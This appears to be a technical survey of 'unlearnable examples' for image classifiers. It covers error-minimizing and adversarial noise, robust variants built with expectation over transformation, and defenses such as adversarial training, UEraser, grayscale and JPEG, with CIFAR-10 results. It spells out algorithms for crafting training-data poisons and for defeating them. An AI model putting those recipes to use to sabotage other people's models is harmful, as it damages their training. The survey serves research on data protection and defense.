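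## Robust error-minimizing noise: unlearnable data built to survive augmentation and adversarial training

Unlearnable examples usually cover the whole training set, whereas Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent poison only a small share of it. They aim to ruin the whole model, so low test accuracy means the poison worked. Early versions survived crops and flips quite well but failed against adversarial training. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Shaopeng Fu and colleagues tried to make noise that survives both at once.

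### Error-minimizing noise

An attack on a finished model normally looks for changes that raise the loss. Huang and colleagues looked for changes that lower it, by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the surrogate's weights. Images that a network already classifies confidently produce tiny gradients. If the noise alone makes the label easy to predict, the image therefore hardly changes the network's weights, and the victim learns little about what the pictured object looks like.

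To make this noise for CIFAR-10, the program trains the surrogate on ten batches, then updates each image's noise in 20 small steps, and repeats both until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images. The surrogate's training has to stay short, probably because a well-trained surrogate would recognize the real objects, leaving little error for the noise to reduce.

This account doesn't explain how the victim comes to rely on the noise, since it starts with random weights and a high loss. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) proposes that the noise is a simple cue to the label, which the network learns instead of the object. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, argue that a linear shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because linear classifiers trained on such data still scored over 30% on clean CIFAR-10 images, while deep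 networks fell as low as 10%. They propose that the noise weakens the statistical dependence between a network's features for clean and for poisoned images. Across the poisons they compared, the drop in dependence had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the drop in accuracy, which supports the idea but doesn't establish the cause.

Huang and colleagues made two kinds of noise, one with a separate pattern for each image and one with a single pattern shared by a whole class. They did not optimize either kind through augmentation. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images after training on the noised data. Training on clean data gives 94.95%. Fast AutoAugment is a fixed mix of contrast, brightness and sharpness changes, rotations and cutout.

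| Victim's added augmentation | Separate noise per image | Shared noise per class |
|---|---|---|
| none beyond shifts, crops, flips and rotations | 19.93% | 16.42% |
| cutout | 19.30% | 14.62% |
| CutMix | 22.40% | 16.19% |
| mixup | 58.51% | 17.63% |
| Fast AutoAugment | 42.70% | 22.89% |

Huang and colleagues call the noise "fairly robust" to augmentation. That is accurate for the shared noise but overstates the robustness of the separate noise, where mixup restored about half of the lost accuracy. But when Zhu and colleagues retested error-minimizing noise, mixup raised accuracy to only 27.22%, so the larger recovery may depend on the training recipe or on how the noise was made.

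### Targeted adversarial poisons

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, by Liam Fowl and colleagues, goes in the opposite direction and raises the loss. The poisoner trains a network on clean data, freezes its weights $\theta^*$, and perturbs each image until the frozen network puts it in a chosen wrong class:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\big).$$

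The function $g$ maps every class to a different one, while the published label stays correct. If $g$ maps dogs to cats, the victim model trains on pictures of dogs that contain faint cat features and are labeled "dog". At test time, the cat features in a clean picture of a cat lead the model to predict "dog".

Fowl and colleagues checked this explanation in two ways. First, they found that victim networks confused the same pairs of classes that the poisoner had chosen. Second, they took a variant in which the optimizer could pick any wrong class and replaced the labels with the frozen network's wrong predictions. This raised a victim's accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%. The perturbed images therefore contained features that a network could learn from, but the original labels assigned those features to the wrong classes.

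Huang and colleagues found that loss-raising noise on individual images didn't stop the network from learning, but their noise may have been too weak. They optimized it for 20 steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and found that using only 50 raised the victim's accuracy from 6.25% to 16.53%.

The targeted poisons, bounded by 8/255, reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 7.25%, which is worse than guessing. Among augmentations that the poisoner hadn't planned for, mixup raised accuracy the most, to 15.86%, followed by blurring (11.94%), CutMix (10.09%) and cutout (8.11%).

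Fowl and colleagues optimized their poisons through differentiable augmentation, but it made little difference. In a comparison on five architectures, leaving it out raised the victims' accuracy by less than 1.5 points. The same step nearly tripled the success rate of Witches' Brew. Augmentation during crafting probably matters more for Witches' Brew because that attack has to change one particular decision using 1% of the images. When every image is poisoned, the victim trains on the perturbations in thousands of cropped and flipped forms and can learn them in those forms.

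### Why adversarial training undoes both

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved a result that covers loss-lowering and loss-raising noise alike. A poisoned image $x_i+\delta_i$ differs from the original by at most ε at any pixel. If the radius of adversarial training, the most the trainer may change any pixel, is also at least ε, one of the available changes is $\eta=-\delta_i$, which restores the original image. The worst case can't be better than this one, so

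$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i+\eta,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

A trainer who makes the right-hand side small also makes the loss on the clean image small, without seeing that image. The theorem is the same result for whole data distributions.

The inequality doesn't guarantee good test accuracy. Training may fail to make the worst-case loss small, the search for η may miss the worst case, and the model may not generalize to new images. If the radius is smaller than the noise, the inequality doesn't apply.

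On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, Tao and colleagues used adversarial training to raise a ResNet-18's accuracy from 15.70% to 84.18% on data poisoned with loss-raising noise, and from 61.35% to 86.74% on data poisoned with loss-lowering noise computed on a fixed network. Adversarial training on clean data gave 85.18%. Adding random noise within the same bound gave only 17.32% and 63.36% on the two poisons. One reason random augmentation does so little here is that a random change is very unlikely to counteract the poison at thousands of pixels at once, while adversarial training searches for such a change.

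Adversarial training can defeat a poison even at a radius well below the poison's noise bound. When Fu and colleagues limited error-minimizing noise to 8/255, a model adversarially trained at radius 2/255 reached 71.43% accuracy and one trained at 4/255 reached 88.62%, compared with 89.51% on clean data. For targeted adversarial poisons, they report 90.53% at 2/255. Zhu and colleagues later measured only 22.48% for the same type of poison and radius, so it is unclear how small a radius defeats it, though both teams found that 4/255 does.

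Adversarial training can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Fowl and colleagues point to a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on clean ImageNet fell from 76.13% to 47.91%. A poison can therefore hurt the trainer even if adversarial training defeats it, because the trainer must choose between a poisoned model and a less accurate one.

### Putting the trainer's worst case into the noise

Fu and colleagues added the trainer's adversarial changes to the error-minimizing objective. If ρ is the adversarial radius that the data owner expects, the objective becomes

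$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i+\eta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The innermost step finds the trainer's most harmful change to an image that already carries noise. The middle step chooses noise that keeps the loss low even after that change, and the outer step trains the surrogate on the result.

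The noise bound ε has to be larger than ρ. Otherwise, adversarial training can choose $\eta_i=-\delta_i$ and remove the noise completely, so the inner maximum is at least the loss on the clean image, whatever noise the owner picks. If ρ is smaller than ε, the trainer can cancel only part of the noise.

Augmentation makes the owner's task harder. In the four-pixel example, the best noise adds 8 to the score, but only 2 on average if the trainer shifts half of the images. An adversarial change of radius ρ can subtract $8\rho$ in either case, because the trainer chooses it after the shift. The trainer therefore needs a radius of 1 to cancel the noise without shifts, but only ¼ with them.

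Real networks change their weights during training, so these numbers don't carry over to them. But the example suggests how noise could survive crops alone, or adversarial training with a small radius alone, and still fail when a trainer uses both.

Fu and colleagues found that noise from the first objective was fragile in this way and added expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\;\max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty\le\rho}\mathcal{L}\big(F(t(x_i+\delta_i)+\eta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

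The steps follow the order of events. The owner fixes the noise before knowing the transformation $t$, and the trainer then computes $\eta_i$ on the transformed image.

### The algorithm

For CIFAR-10, the surrogate is a ResNet-18. The transformations are the random flips and crops that the victim uses, which are the same as in the Witches' Brew experiments.

1. The program takes a batch of 128 images and gives each one fresh starting noise.
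2. It draws five random transformations and applies each to the noisy images.
3. For each transformed version, it takes ten gradient steps to find the adversarial change that raises the surrogate's loss the most.
4. Holding those changes fixed, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise and averages it over the five versions.
5. It moves every pixel of the noise by ε/5 in the direction that lowers the loss, and clips the result to the bound.
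6. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 5, it draws one more transformation, finds one more adversarial change, and updates the surrogate's weights on the resulting images.

The program repeats this 5,000 times, then uses the finished surrogate to compute the noise that the owner will publish. Holding the adversarial change fixed in step 4 is an approximation, because the change depends on the noise. The approximation is used because the change comes from an iterative search, which gives no formula to differentiate.

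Because of the nested loops, each surrogate update needs about 560 gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training. Fu and colleagues report that generating the noise for CIFAR-10 took 22.6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 0.4 hours for plain error-minimizing noise.

### What the sampled transformations contributed

The paper's ablation compares noise made with and without EOT. Its main results also include plain error-minimizing noise and noise made with EOT but not designed to withstand adversarial training (ρ = 0). Together, these comparisons show the separate effects of EOT and of designing for adversarial training. All the noise in the table has a bound of 8/255, and all the victim models were trained with random crops and flips.

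| What the owner planned for | Ordinary training | Adversarial training at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 13.20% | 71.43% |
| augmentation only | 15.18% | 75.42% |
| adversarial training at 2/255 only | 29.15% | 91.69% |
| both | 20.60% | 25.41% |
| clean data, for comparison | 94.66% | 92.37% |

When the victim combined augmentation with adversarial training, noise designed for only one of them worked no better than noise designed for neither. Noise designed for adversarial training without EOT worked worst, lowering the victim's accuracy by less than a percentage point compared with training on clean data. Noise designed for both held accuracy to about 25%.

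All four versions worked under ordinary training. Noise built for a radius of 4/255 was even stronger without EOT, cutting accuracy to 18.55%, compared with 27.09% with EOT. But when the victim trained adversarially at 2/255, accuracy was 91.76% without EOT and 30.69% with it. CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, shows the same pattern.

Fu and colleagues write that standard augmentation "can easily make the conferred unlearnability invalid", and that noise made without EOT has no protective ability. Their results support this only for victims who also train adversarially. When victims used augmentation alone, noise made without EOT still cut accuracy by at least 65 points.

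The ablation also doesn't include a victim who trains adversarially without augmentation. If noise made without EOT worked against that victim, that would show that augmentation is what defeats the noise. Without that result, EOT might be helping for another reason. Its random transformations affect the surrogate's training as well as the noise, so removing them probably also makes the surrogate less like the victim's network.

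A later result suggests the precision of the average isn't crucial. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, varied the number of random draws per noise step in a related method. Going from one draw to six lowered the victim's accuracy by nearly eight points, far less than the 66-point difference between noise with and without EOT in the table.

### The surrogate matters more than the inner maximum

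The method uses adversarial changes both when optimizing the noise and when training the surrogate. Liu and colleagues also removed each use in turn and tested the resulting noise on a victim model trained adversarially at radius 4/255.

| Version | Victim's accuracy | Time to make the noise |
|---|---|---|
| full method | 46.72% | 22 hours |
| adversarial changes only in the noise step | 88.28% | 15 hours |
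| adversarial changes only in surrogate training | 37.90% | 6 hours |

The noise gave almost no protection when the surrogate wasn't adversarially trained. Removing the inner maximum from the noise step, however, made the method work better and cut its running time to about a quarter. So the objective's aim of making noise that withstands the trainer's worst change doesn't explain why the method succeeds. The surrogate's resemblance to the network later trained on the noisy data seems to matter more. Liu and colleagues suspect that noise optimized against worst-case changes overfits to them because those changes are too alike. Their successor method uses random changes in the noise step instead.

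An adversarially trained surrogate doesn't help every poison, though. When Fowl and colleagues computed their poisons on an adversarially trained network, ordinary ResNet-18 victims still reached 81.79% accuracy. They kept that network fixed while optimizing the perturbations, whereas the surrogate for robust error-minimizing noise trains on the noisy images throughout.

### Where the protection ends

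The owner has to choose ρ before publishing, without knowing which radius the trainer will use. The table shows how noise bounded by 8/255 performed on CIFAR-10 when the guess was right or wrong.

| Victim's radius | Noise built for 1/255 | Built for 2/255 | Built for 4/255 | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 13.05% | 20.60% | 27.09% | 94.66% |
| 2/255 | 29.78% | 25.41% | 30.69% | 92.37% |
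| 3/255 | 73.08% | 46.18% | 35.80% | 90.90% |
| 4/255 | 86.34% | 75.14% | 48.16% | 89.51% |

An uncertain owner should prefer the larger value, because guessing too low can ruin the protection, while guessing too high weakens it only slightly. (The dataset owners in *Data Taggants* had no such safe choice.) Even a correct guess gives only partial protection at 4/255, where the victim model still classifies nearly half of the test images correctly.

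The protection soon disappears once the adversarial training radius exceeds half the noise bound. In the 2026 retest by Zhu and colleagues, models adversarially trained on data with robust error-minimizing noise reached 39.45% accuracy at radius 4/255, 81.91% at 6/255 and 85.99% at 8/255. The last figure is slightly higher than the 85.10% they measured on clean data. Accuracy stayed below 27% under ordinary training with mixup, CutMix or cutout, although the noise had been optimized only through crops and flips.

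The data owner can respond with stronger noise, though it is easier to see. When the noise was bounded at 16/255 and built to withstand adversarial training at a radius of 8/255, a model trained at that radius reached only 36.37% accuracy, compared with 84.79% on clean data. The trainer can't keep raising the radius either. Huang and colleagues note that adversarial training at 16/255 has trouble converging even on small datasets.

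A trainer can also filter the images first, a step the data owner didn't plan for. Fu and colleagues took training images with poison noise bounded by 16/255 and smoothed them with a 3×3 averaging filter before adversarial training. With an adversarial training radius of 2/255, the victim model reached only 28.60% accuracy. At 8/255 it reached 68.70%, close to the 74.74% that the same treatment gave on clean data. The filter and the large radius together recovered most of the accuracy lost to the poison, but they also lowered accuracy by 20 points compared with ordinary training on clean images.

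The victim's architecture also matters. Against noise computed on a ResNet-18 and built for 4/255, victims adversarially trained at 4/255 reached 40.65% accuracy with a ResNet-50 and 65.23% with a VGG-16. A DenseNet-121, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, reached 81.48%, less than two points below its accuracy on clean data. Fu and colleagues suggest this is partly because DenseNet-121 does relatively poorly in adversarial training anyway. That doesn't help the data's owner much, because a trainer who switched to DenseNet-121 would lose only about eight points compared with a ResNet-18 trained the same way on clean data. The exception seems specific to adversarial training, since Zhu and colleagues found that the noise reduced an ordinarily trained DenseNet-121 to 21.87%.

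All the results so far assume that the owner perturbs the whole training set, but a company that scrapes the web will usually have unprotected images too. Fu and colleagues protected a random part of CIFAR-10 with noise built for 4/255 and compared models trained on the full dataset with models trained only on the clean images.

| Share protected | Victim's radius | Clean remainder only | Clean and protected images |
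|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2/255 | 88.65% | 88.45% |
| 80% | 2/255 | 83.37% | 82.98% |
| 60% | 4/255 | 85.07% | 89.61% |
| 80% | 4/255 | 79.41% | 88.09% |

At radius 2/255, adding the protected images didn't raise accuracy, so the noise kept the model from learning from them. But the clean fifth of the dataset was enough for 83% accuracy without them. At 4/255, adding the protected images raised accuracy by almost nine points when they made up 80% of the data, so the model was learning from them. When every image was protected, accuracy at the same radius was only 48.16%. The clean images may teach the network enough about real objects for it to recognize those objects under the noise.

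Some people want to hide only their own pictures. Huang and colleagues tested this in face recognition by adding plain error-minimizing noise to all the training photographs of 50 people out of 10,575. The trained model recognized new, clean photographs of those 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else. But it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned to compare faces by training on the thousands of people whose pictures had no noise.

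## Unlearnable examples since 2023: new augmentations and the poisons made to resist them

Robust error-minimizing noise was designed to withstand crops, flips and adversarial training. In 2023, other researchers proposed ways to learn from protected images that needed less computation. One was to pick whichever augmentation raises the loss most, and another was ordinary image compression. Data owners have since looked for noise that survives these changes too. Low accuracy on clean test images still means that the protection is working, and random guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10.

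### Picking the augmentation with the highest loss

In *Learning the Unlearnable* (2023), Qin and colleagues introduced UEraser, which makes several augmented copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss. MaxUp selects copies the same way, but UEraser uses stronger augmentations than cutout. It combines a plasma transform, which varies brightness or contrast in random cloud-like patterns, with TrivialAugment, which applies a random operation from a standard list, and channel shuffling, which reorders the red, green and blue channels.

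Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, explain why the loss is a useful guide to whether an augmentation has damaged the noise. A network that relies on the noise has almost no loss on an image whose noise is intact, because it can predict the label from the noise. If an augmentation raises the loss sharply, it has probably damaged the noise, and the network has to learn from the picture instead. This matters most early in training, so UEraser later switches to one randomly augmented copy per image.

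Dang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with UEraser for 200 epochs on six protected versions of CIFAR-10. Accuracy reached 83.88% with plain error-minimizing noise and between 88.39% and 90.21% with the other five poisons, compared with 91.93% on clean data. The results depended heavily on the order of UEraser's operations, and a poor order lowered accuracy on the error-minimizing noise to 69.24%.

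In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured much lower accuracy with UEraser than Dang and colleagues did on some of the same poisons. The largest gap was for self-ensemble protection (SEP), which computes its noise on several snapshots of a network in training. Wang and colleagues report 22.79% accuracy, and Dang and colleagues 89.74%. Training length may explain the gap, since Wang and colleagues trained for only 80 epochs, and Dang and colleagues say UEraser raises the training time on CIFAR-10 from 30 epochs to 200.

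Neither team tested noise that a data owner had optimized through UEraser's own operations. Such optimization is technically possible because gradients pass easily through channel shuffling and brightness changes.

### Grayscale and JPEG

*Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023), by Zhuoran Liu, Zhengyu Zhao and Martha Larson, applies fixed changes to the training images instead of random ones. The trainer converts every image to grayscale or compresses it heavily as a JPEG, then trains as usual.

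Grayscale conversion replaces each pixel's three color values with a weighted average, usually 0.299 of the red, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. If noise adds 8 to the red and blue values and subtracts 8 from the green, the average changes by only −1.4, whereas adding 8 to all three values raises it by 8. Grayscale therefore removes differences between the color channels but keeps changes that the channels share.

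JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a mix of patterns, from flat brightness to fine checkering. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, more coarsely for finer patterns. At quality 10, a very strong compression setting, the standard brightness table rounds the flat component in steps of 80 and the finest component in steps of 255. Brightening a whole block by 8 levels changes the flat component by 64, which is usually enough to change the rounded value. Changing each pixel by at most 8 levels can change the finest component by only about 53, so rounding usually removes the change.

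Wang and colleagues tested grayscale and JPEG compression on 12 older poisons. Grayscale raised accuracy on error-minimizing noise from 18.26% to 89.09%, but accuracy on SEP stayed at 9.66%. With JPEG compression, accuracy was between 78.91% and 81.58% on 11 of the 12 poisons, but only 43.31% on CUDA, which blurs the images with a different filter for each class and has no fixed limit on how much a pixel can change.

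Grayscale and JPEG compression both discard real information as well as noise. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026), a model trained on clean CIFAR-10 scored 91.45% with crops and flips alone, 88.84% with grayscale added and 83.90% with JPEG at quality 10.

Most of the JPEG results come from tests on poisons whose owners hadn't planned for compression. Dang and colleagues write that owners can easily use the same simple operations to defeat image shortcut squeezing. They cite an earlier paper from their own group but give no figures. An owner could also try the workaround that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used against a JPEG-based defense.

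### Noise trained against random changes

Yixin Liu and colleagues introduced stable error-minimizing noise (SEM) in 2023 as a successor to robust error-minimizing noise. SEM gets its robustness by optimizing the noise through transformations. At each step, their program draws several random crops and flips, adds random pixel noise to each result and averages the gradients.

The change made the noise more effective and cut the time to compute it from 22 hours to 6. With a noise bound of 8/255, a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on SEM at radius 2/255 reached 11.49% accuracy, compared with 25.41% on the earlier noise. At radius 4/255, the accuracies were 31.92% and 48.16%.

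The data owner still has to guess the trainer's adversarial training radius. When the random noise used in crafting was limited to 1/255, a model trained at 4/255 reached 67.52% accuracy. SEM also inherited a weakness against DenseNet-121, which reached 77.85% under adversarial training on the poisoned data, compared with 83.27% on clean data. In a small face-recognition test with ten people, SEM held accuracy to between 7% and 11% at every radius tried, while clean data gave 51% to 69%.

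SEM was not designed to resist grayscale or UEraser, but it withstood both better than its predecessor, robust error-minimizing noise. Wang and colleagues measured 31.94% accuracy for SEM under grayscale, compared with 66.16% for the older noise, and 39.29% under UEraser, compared with 43.34%. Neither noise withstood JPEG compression, under which accuracy was about 81% for both.

*ARMOR* (2025) uses augmentation more directly to strengthen unlearnable noise. The data owner doesn't know which augmentations the trainer will use, so the method selects a substitute that keeps the distribution of augmented images close to that of the originals. It applies this substitute while crafting the noise. The surrogate model also has an extra module that relates distant parts of the image to each other.

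The available figures for *ARMOR* come from CIFAR-10 datasets in which the owner protected only some classes and the trainer used augmentation. With two of the ten classes protected by a separate pattern for each image, the model correctly classified 28.65% of test images from those classes, compared with 50.80% for plain error-minimizing noise. With five classes protected, the figures were 7.40% and 26.19%. The improvement comes from the new surrogate as well as the augmentation. These figures can't be compared directly with results for fully protected datasets, because the trainer still had clean images from the other classes.

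### Noise from a linear classifier

An owner can also choose a signal that common transformations leave mostly intact, without simulating any transformation. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* showed that synthetic noise is enough to make data unlearnable if a linear classifier can identify the classes from the noise alone. Perturbation-induced linearization (PIL), published in January 2026, uses a linear classifier to generate its noise.

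The owner first trains a linear classifier $G$ on the clean images. $G$ multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class. The owner then freezes $G$ and finds noise that minimizes

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(G(\delta_i),y_i\big)+(1-\lambda)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(G(x_i-\delta_i),u\big),$$

with every pixel of $\delta_i$ limited to 8/255. The first term makes the noise alone reveal the label. The second makes the linear classifier's prediction for the published image, $x_i-\delta_i$, as close as possible to $u$, which gives every class the same probability. The default weight is $\lambda=0.9$. The whole calculation took about 40 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 15 hours for robust error-minimizing noise in the same test.

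Jinlin Liu and colleagues checked that a network trained on PIL data follows the noise. They added noise taken at random from the training images to clean test images, and the network gave the label that matched the noise 96.36% of the time.

PIL survived every augmentation tested. The victim's accuracy was 12.87% with crops and flips, 17.01% with grayscale added, and between 10.79% and 19.30% with rotation, perspective changes, channel shuffling, cutout, CutMix or mixup. PIL's optimization included none of these. The victim can probably still learn the noise after augmentation alters it, as it apparently does with Checkerboard.

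JPEG compression was more effective, raising accuracy to 35.26% at quality 90, 50.87% at quality 50 and 76.71% at quality 10. Adversarial training at 4/255 raised it to 83.36%, three points below the result on clean data. The PIL paper argues that the poison still protects the owner's data in practice because adversarial training takes so much compute. However, JPEG compression at quality 10 recovers most of the accuracy with almost no compute.

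Linearly separable noise can still fail under augmentation. The synthetic noise from *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* is also linearly separable, and it withstood moderate JPEG compression better than PIL did, holding accuracy to 34.72% at quality 50. But converting the images to grayscale raised accuracy to 82.79%, probably because the noise consists of colored patches.

The same tests show that augmentation can help the data owner. Without augmentation, a network trained on SEP data reached 28.43% accuracy. Adding crops and flips lowered this to 8.94%, even though the same step raised accuracy on clean data by more than seven points.

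### Combining fine noise with a color shift

Wang and colleagues introduced their own poison, DUNE, in May 2026. It combines two signals, and removing each takes a different treatment. One is fine noise of up to 8/255 per pixel, optimized to make pretrained networks assign each image to the class three places further along the class list. This resembles the targeted adversarial poisons of Fowl and colleagues.

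The other signal is a slight change in overall color. Every image in a class gets the same three offsets, one each for red, green and blue. DUNE finds them with particle swarm optimization, which needs no gradients because it tries many candidates and moves them towards the best ones found so far. Five snapshots of a network guide both searches. A flat color shift survives JPEG and a fine pattern can survive grayscale, and DUNE relies on this instead of simulating the trainer's transformations during optimization.

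An ablation shows how each of the two parts compensates for the other's weaknesses. The first three rows of the table report results with a single network instead of five snapshots.

| Version of DUNE | No added treatment | Grayscale | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine noise only | 28.59% | 18.68% | 80.66% |
| color shift only | 32.41% | 70.93% | 47.25% |
| both | 26.28% | 17.99% | 42.54% |
| both, with five snapshots | 12.54% | 11.85% | 31.18% |

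The color shift gives DUNE an advantage over poisons that stay within 8/255. DUNE adds the shift on top of its fine noise and keeps it small with penalties on visible differences, not a fixed pixel bound. Such a bound can weaken a poison. When Jinlin Liu and colleagues limited CUDA to 8/255, a model trained on its images with only crops and flips reached 87.45% accuracy.

A trainer who knows about the color shift can remove it by subtracting each channel's average from every pixel in that channel. If the owner has added a constant $c$ to a channel $x$, then

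$$(x+c)-\operatorname{mean}(x+c)=x-\operatorname{mean}(x),$$

so the offset disappears completely, apart from pixels that were already at the limit of the brightness scale. JPEG can then deal with the fine noise. Wang and colleagues tested per-image channel normalization followed by JPEG, and accuracy on DUNE rose to 67.97%. The same combination gave 79.22% to 81.89% on six older poisons. DUNE still did better than those, but lost much of its lead to two quick preprocessing steps.

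Adding random color shifts and pixel noise was much less effective, and accuracy stayed below 30%. Random shifts make the color signal less reliable, but its average over many images still differs between classes, so the network can keep using it.

### Training the noise with parts of the spectrum missing

In June 2026, Cai, Xu and colleagues returned to optimizing poisons through transformations in *FUSE*. They began with a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail and leaves broad shapes. Filtering the training images raised accuracy on five older poisons to between 23.56% and 54.16%, compared with 90.41% on clean images filtered the same way.

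FUSE trains a small network to generate the noise. At each step, the program converts the protected image into spatial frequencies, deletes a random band of them and converts the rest back into an image:

$$t_M(x+\delta)=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M\odot\mathcal{F}(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $M$ is a mask that is 0 in the deleted band and 1 elsewhere. The generator learns noise that keeps the surrogate's loss low whichever band is deleted. This is expectation over transformation (EOT) with random filters instead of random crops.

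Two further terms support the masking. One rewards noise whose energy is spread over many frequencies, and the other uses the surrogate's predictions on the fine part of the image as a target for the coarse part.

| Version of FUSE | Low-pass filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 10.13% | 9.41% |
| no random masking | 57.35% | 11.13% |
| no reward for spreading energy | 15.13% | 10.79% |
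| no link between coarse and fine parts | 17.00% | 11.50% |

Random masking made little difference on unfiltered images but a difference of 47 points on filtered ones. This is strong evidence that optimizing unlearnable noise through a transformation can protect it from that transformation.

FUSE's protection partly carried over to JPEG compression. In tests that combined compression with a low-pass filter, models trained on FUSE images reached 10.98% accuracy at JPEG quality 90, 25.41% at quality 50 and 54.56% at quality 10, compared with 82.24% for clean images at quality 10. Accuracy on FUSE stayed below 15% with cutout, CutMix or mixup.

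Cai and colleagues also tested a method from *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023). It combines the heavy augmentation common in contrastive learning with adversarial noise computed on a very simple network, and takes less time than full adversarial training. Accuracy rose to between 64.34% and 88.01% on four older poisons but reached only 25.07% on FUSE.

The result for adversarial training is harder to accept. Cai and colleagues report 10.80% accuracy on FUSE, whose noise is bounded by 8/255, and 84.99% on clean data. They don't state the training radius, but other teams got about 85% on clean data with a radius of 8/255, which is large enough for the trainer to cancel the noise completely. Adversarial training could still have scored this low on FUSE if it failed to fit the worst-case images or used a smaller radius. Another team should repeat the test before anyone relies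 on the figure.

### Learning the augmentation by gradient ascent

In October 2026, Dang and colleagues published GAA, a method that learns which augmentations to use. It searches up to 18 operations, including rotations, color changes, blur and grayscale, while UEraser chooses among a few hand-picked ones.

The trainer first trains a surrogate on the protected images until it relies on the noise, then freezes its weights $\theta_s$. A policy $\phi$ controls which operations to apply and how strongly. The program adjusts $\phi$ to maximize

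$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(T_\phi(x),\theta_s),y\big)-0.1\,\|h(T_\phi(x))-h(x)\|^2-0.1\,\|T_\phi(x)-x\|^2,$$

where $x$ is a protected image, $T_\phi(x)$ is its augmented version and $h$ gives its features in a pretrained network. The first term rewards changes that break the shortcut. The other two discourage changes that raise the loss by destroying the picture. During the search, the program applies every operation and averages the resulting images, with weights that it can adjust by gradient ascent. The victim then trains with operations sampled according to those weights, using UEraser's highest-loss rule for the first 50 epochs.

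GAA reached 80.0% accuracy on error-minimizing noise. Random choices from the same operations gave 77.29%, so the gradient search helped a little. But UEraser reached 83.88% with a much smaller set of operations, and it also beat GAA on the other five poisons.

A policy learned on one kind of noise can fail badly on another. When Dang and colleagues applied the policy learned on error-minimizing noise to autoregressive noise, which a fixed formula generates without using the images, accuracy was 22.10%, compared with 48.01% for random choices and 89.36% for UEraser. On a third poison, the neural tangent generalization attack, learning a new policy raised accuracy from 54.95% to 85.88%. A trainer would therefore have to run the search on the data they collected, which might contain several kinds of noise.

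Dang and colleagues argue that GAA would resist an owner who plans for it, but they didn't test this. They reason that noise that survives grayscale no longer raises the surrogate's loss under grayscale, so the search moves to other operations. This works only if the owner has overlooked something. An owner could optimize the noise through all 18 operations at once, and GAA's differentiable pipeline would make that easier. The noise might then become too weak to work, as in the four-pixel example, but this would have to be tested.

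### Who led in the latest tests

The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on fully protected data. Wang and colleagues ran the tests in the first six rows, except those in the GAA column, which come from Dang and colleagues. The last two rows come from the papers that introduced PIL and FUSE. A dash means the sources report no test.

| Poison | No added treatment | UEraser | GAA | Grayscale | Strong JPEG |
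|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise (2021) | 18.26% | 82.08% | 80.0% | 89.09% | 78.91% |
| Targeted adversarial poisons (2021) | 31.41% | 66.46% | 80.0% | 20.99% | 81.32% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise (2022) | 25.81% | 43.34% | – | 66.16% | 80.99% |
| SEP (2023) | 9.42% | 22.79% | 78.06% | 9.66% | 81.12% |
| SEM (2023) | 15.94% | 39.29% | – | 31.94% | 81.58% |
| DUNE (May 2026) | 13.26% | 19.55% | – | 10.18% | 28.88% |
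| PIL (January 2026) | 12.87% | – | – | 17.01% | 76.71% |
| FUSE (June 2026) | 9.41% | – | – | – | 54.56% |

The two identical GAA figures may include a copying error, since the results for random choices on those two poisons are identical as well.

The grayscale and JPEG columns are reasonably comparable across teams. Jinlin Liu and colleagues tested six of the same older poisons as Wang and colleagues. The two teams' results for JPEG at quality 10 differ by about two points or less for all six poisons, and their grayscale results differ by about three points or less for five of them. FUSE's JPEG test was harsher because it added a low-pass filter.

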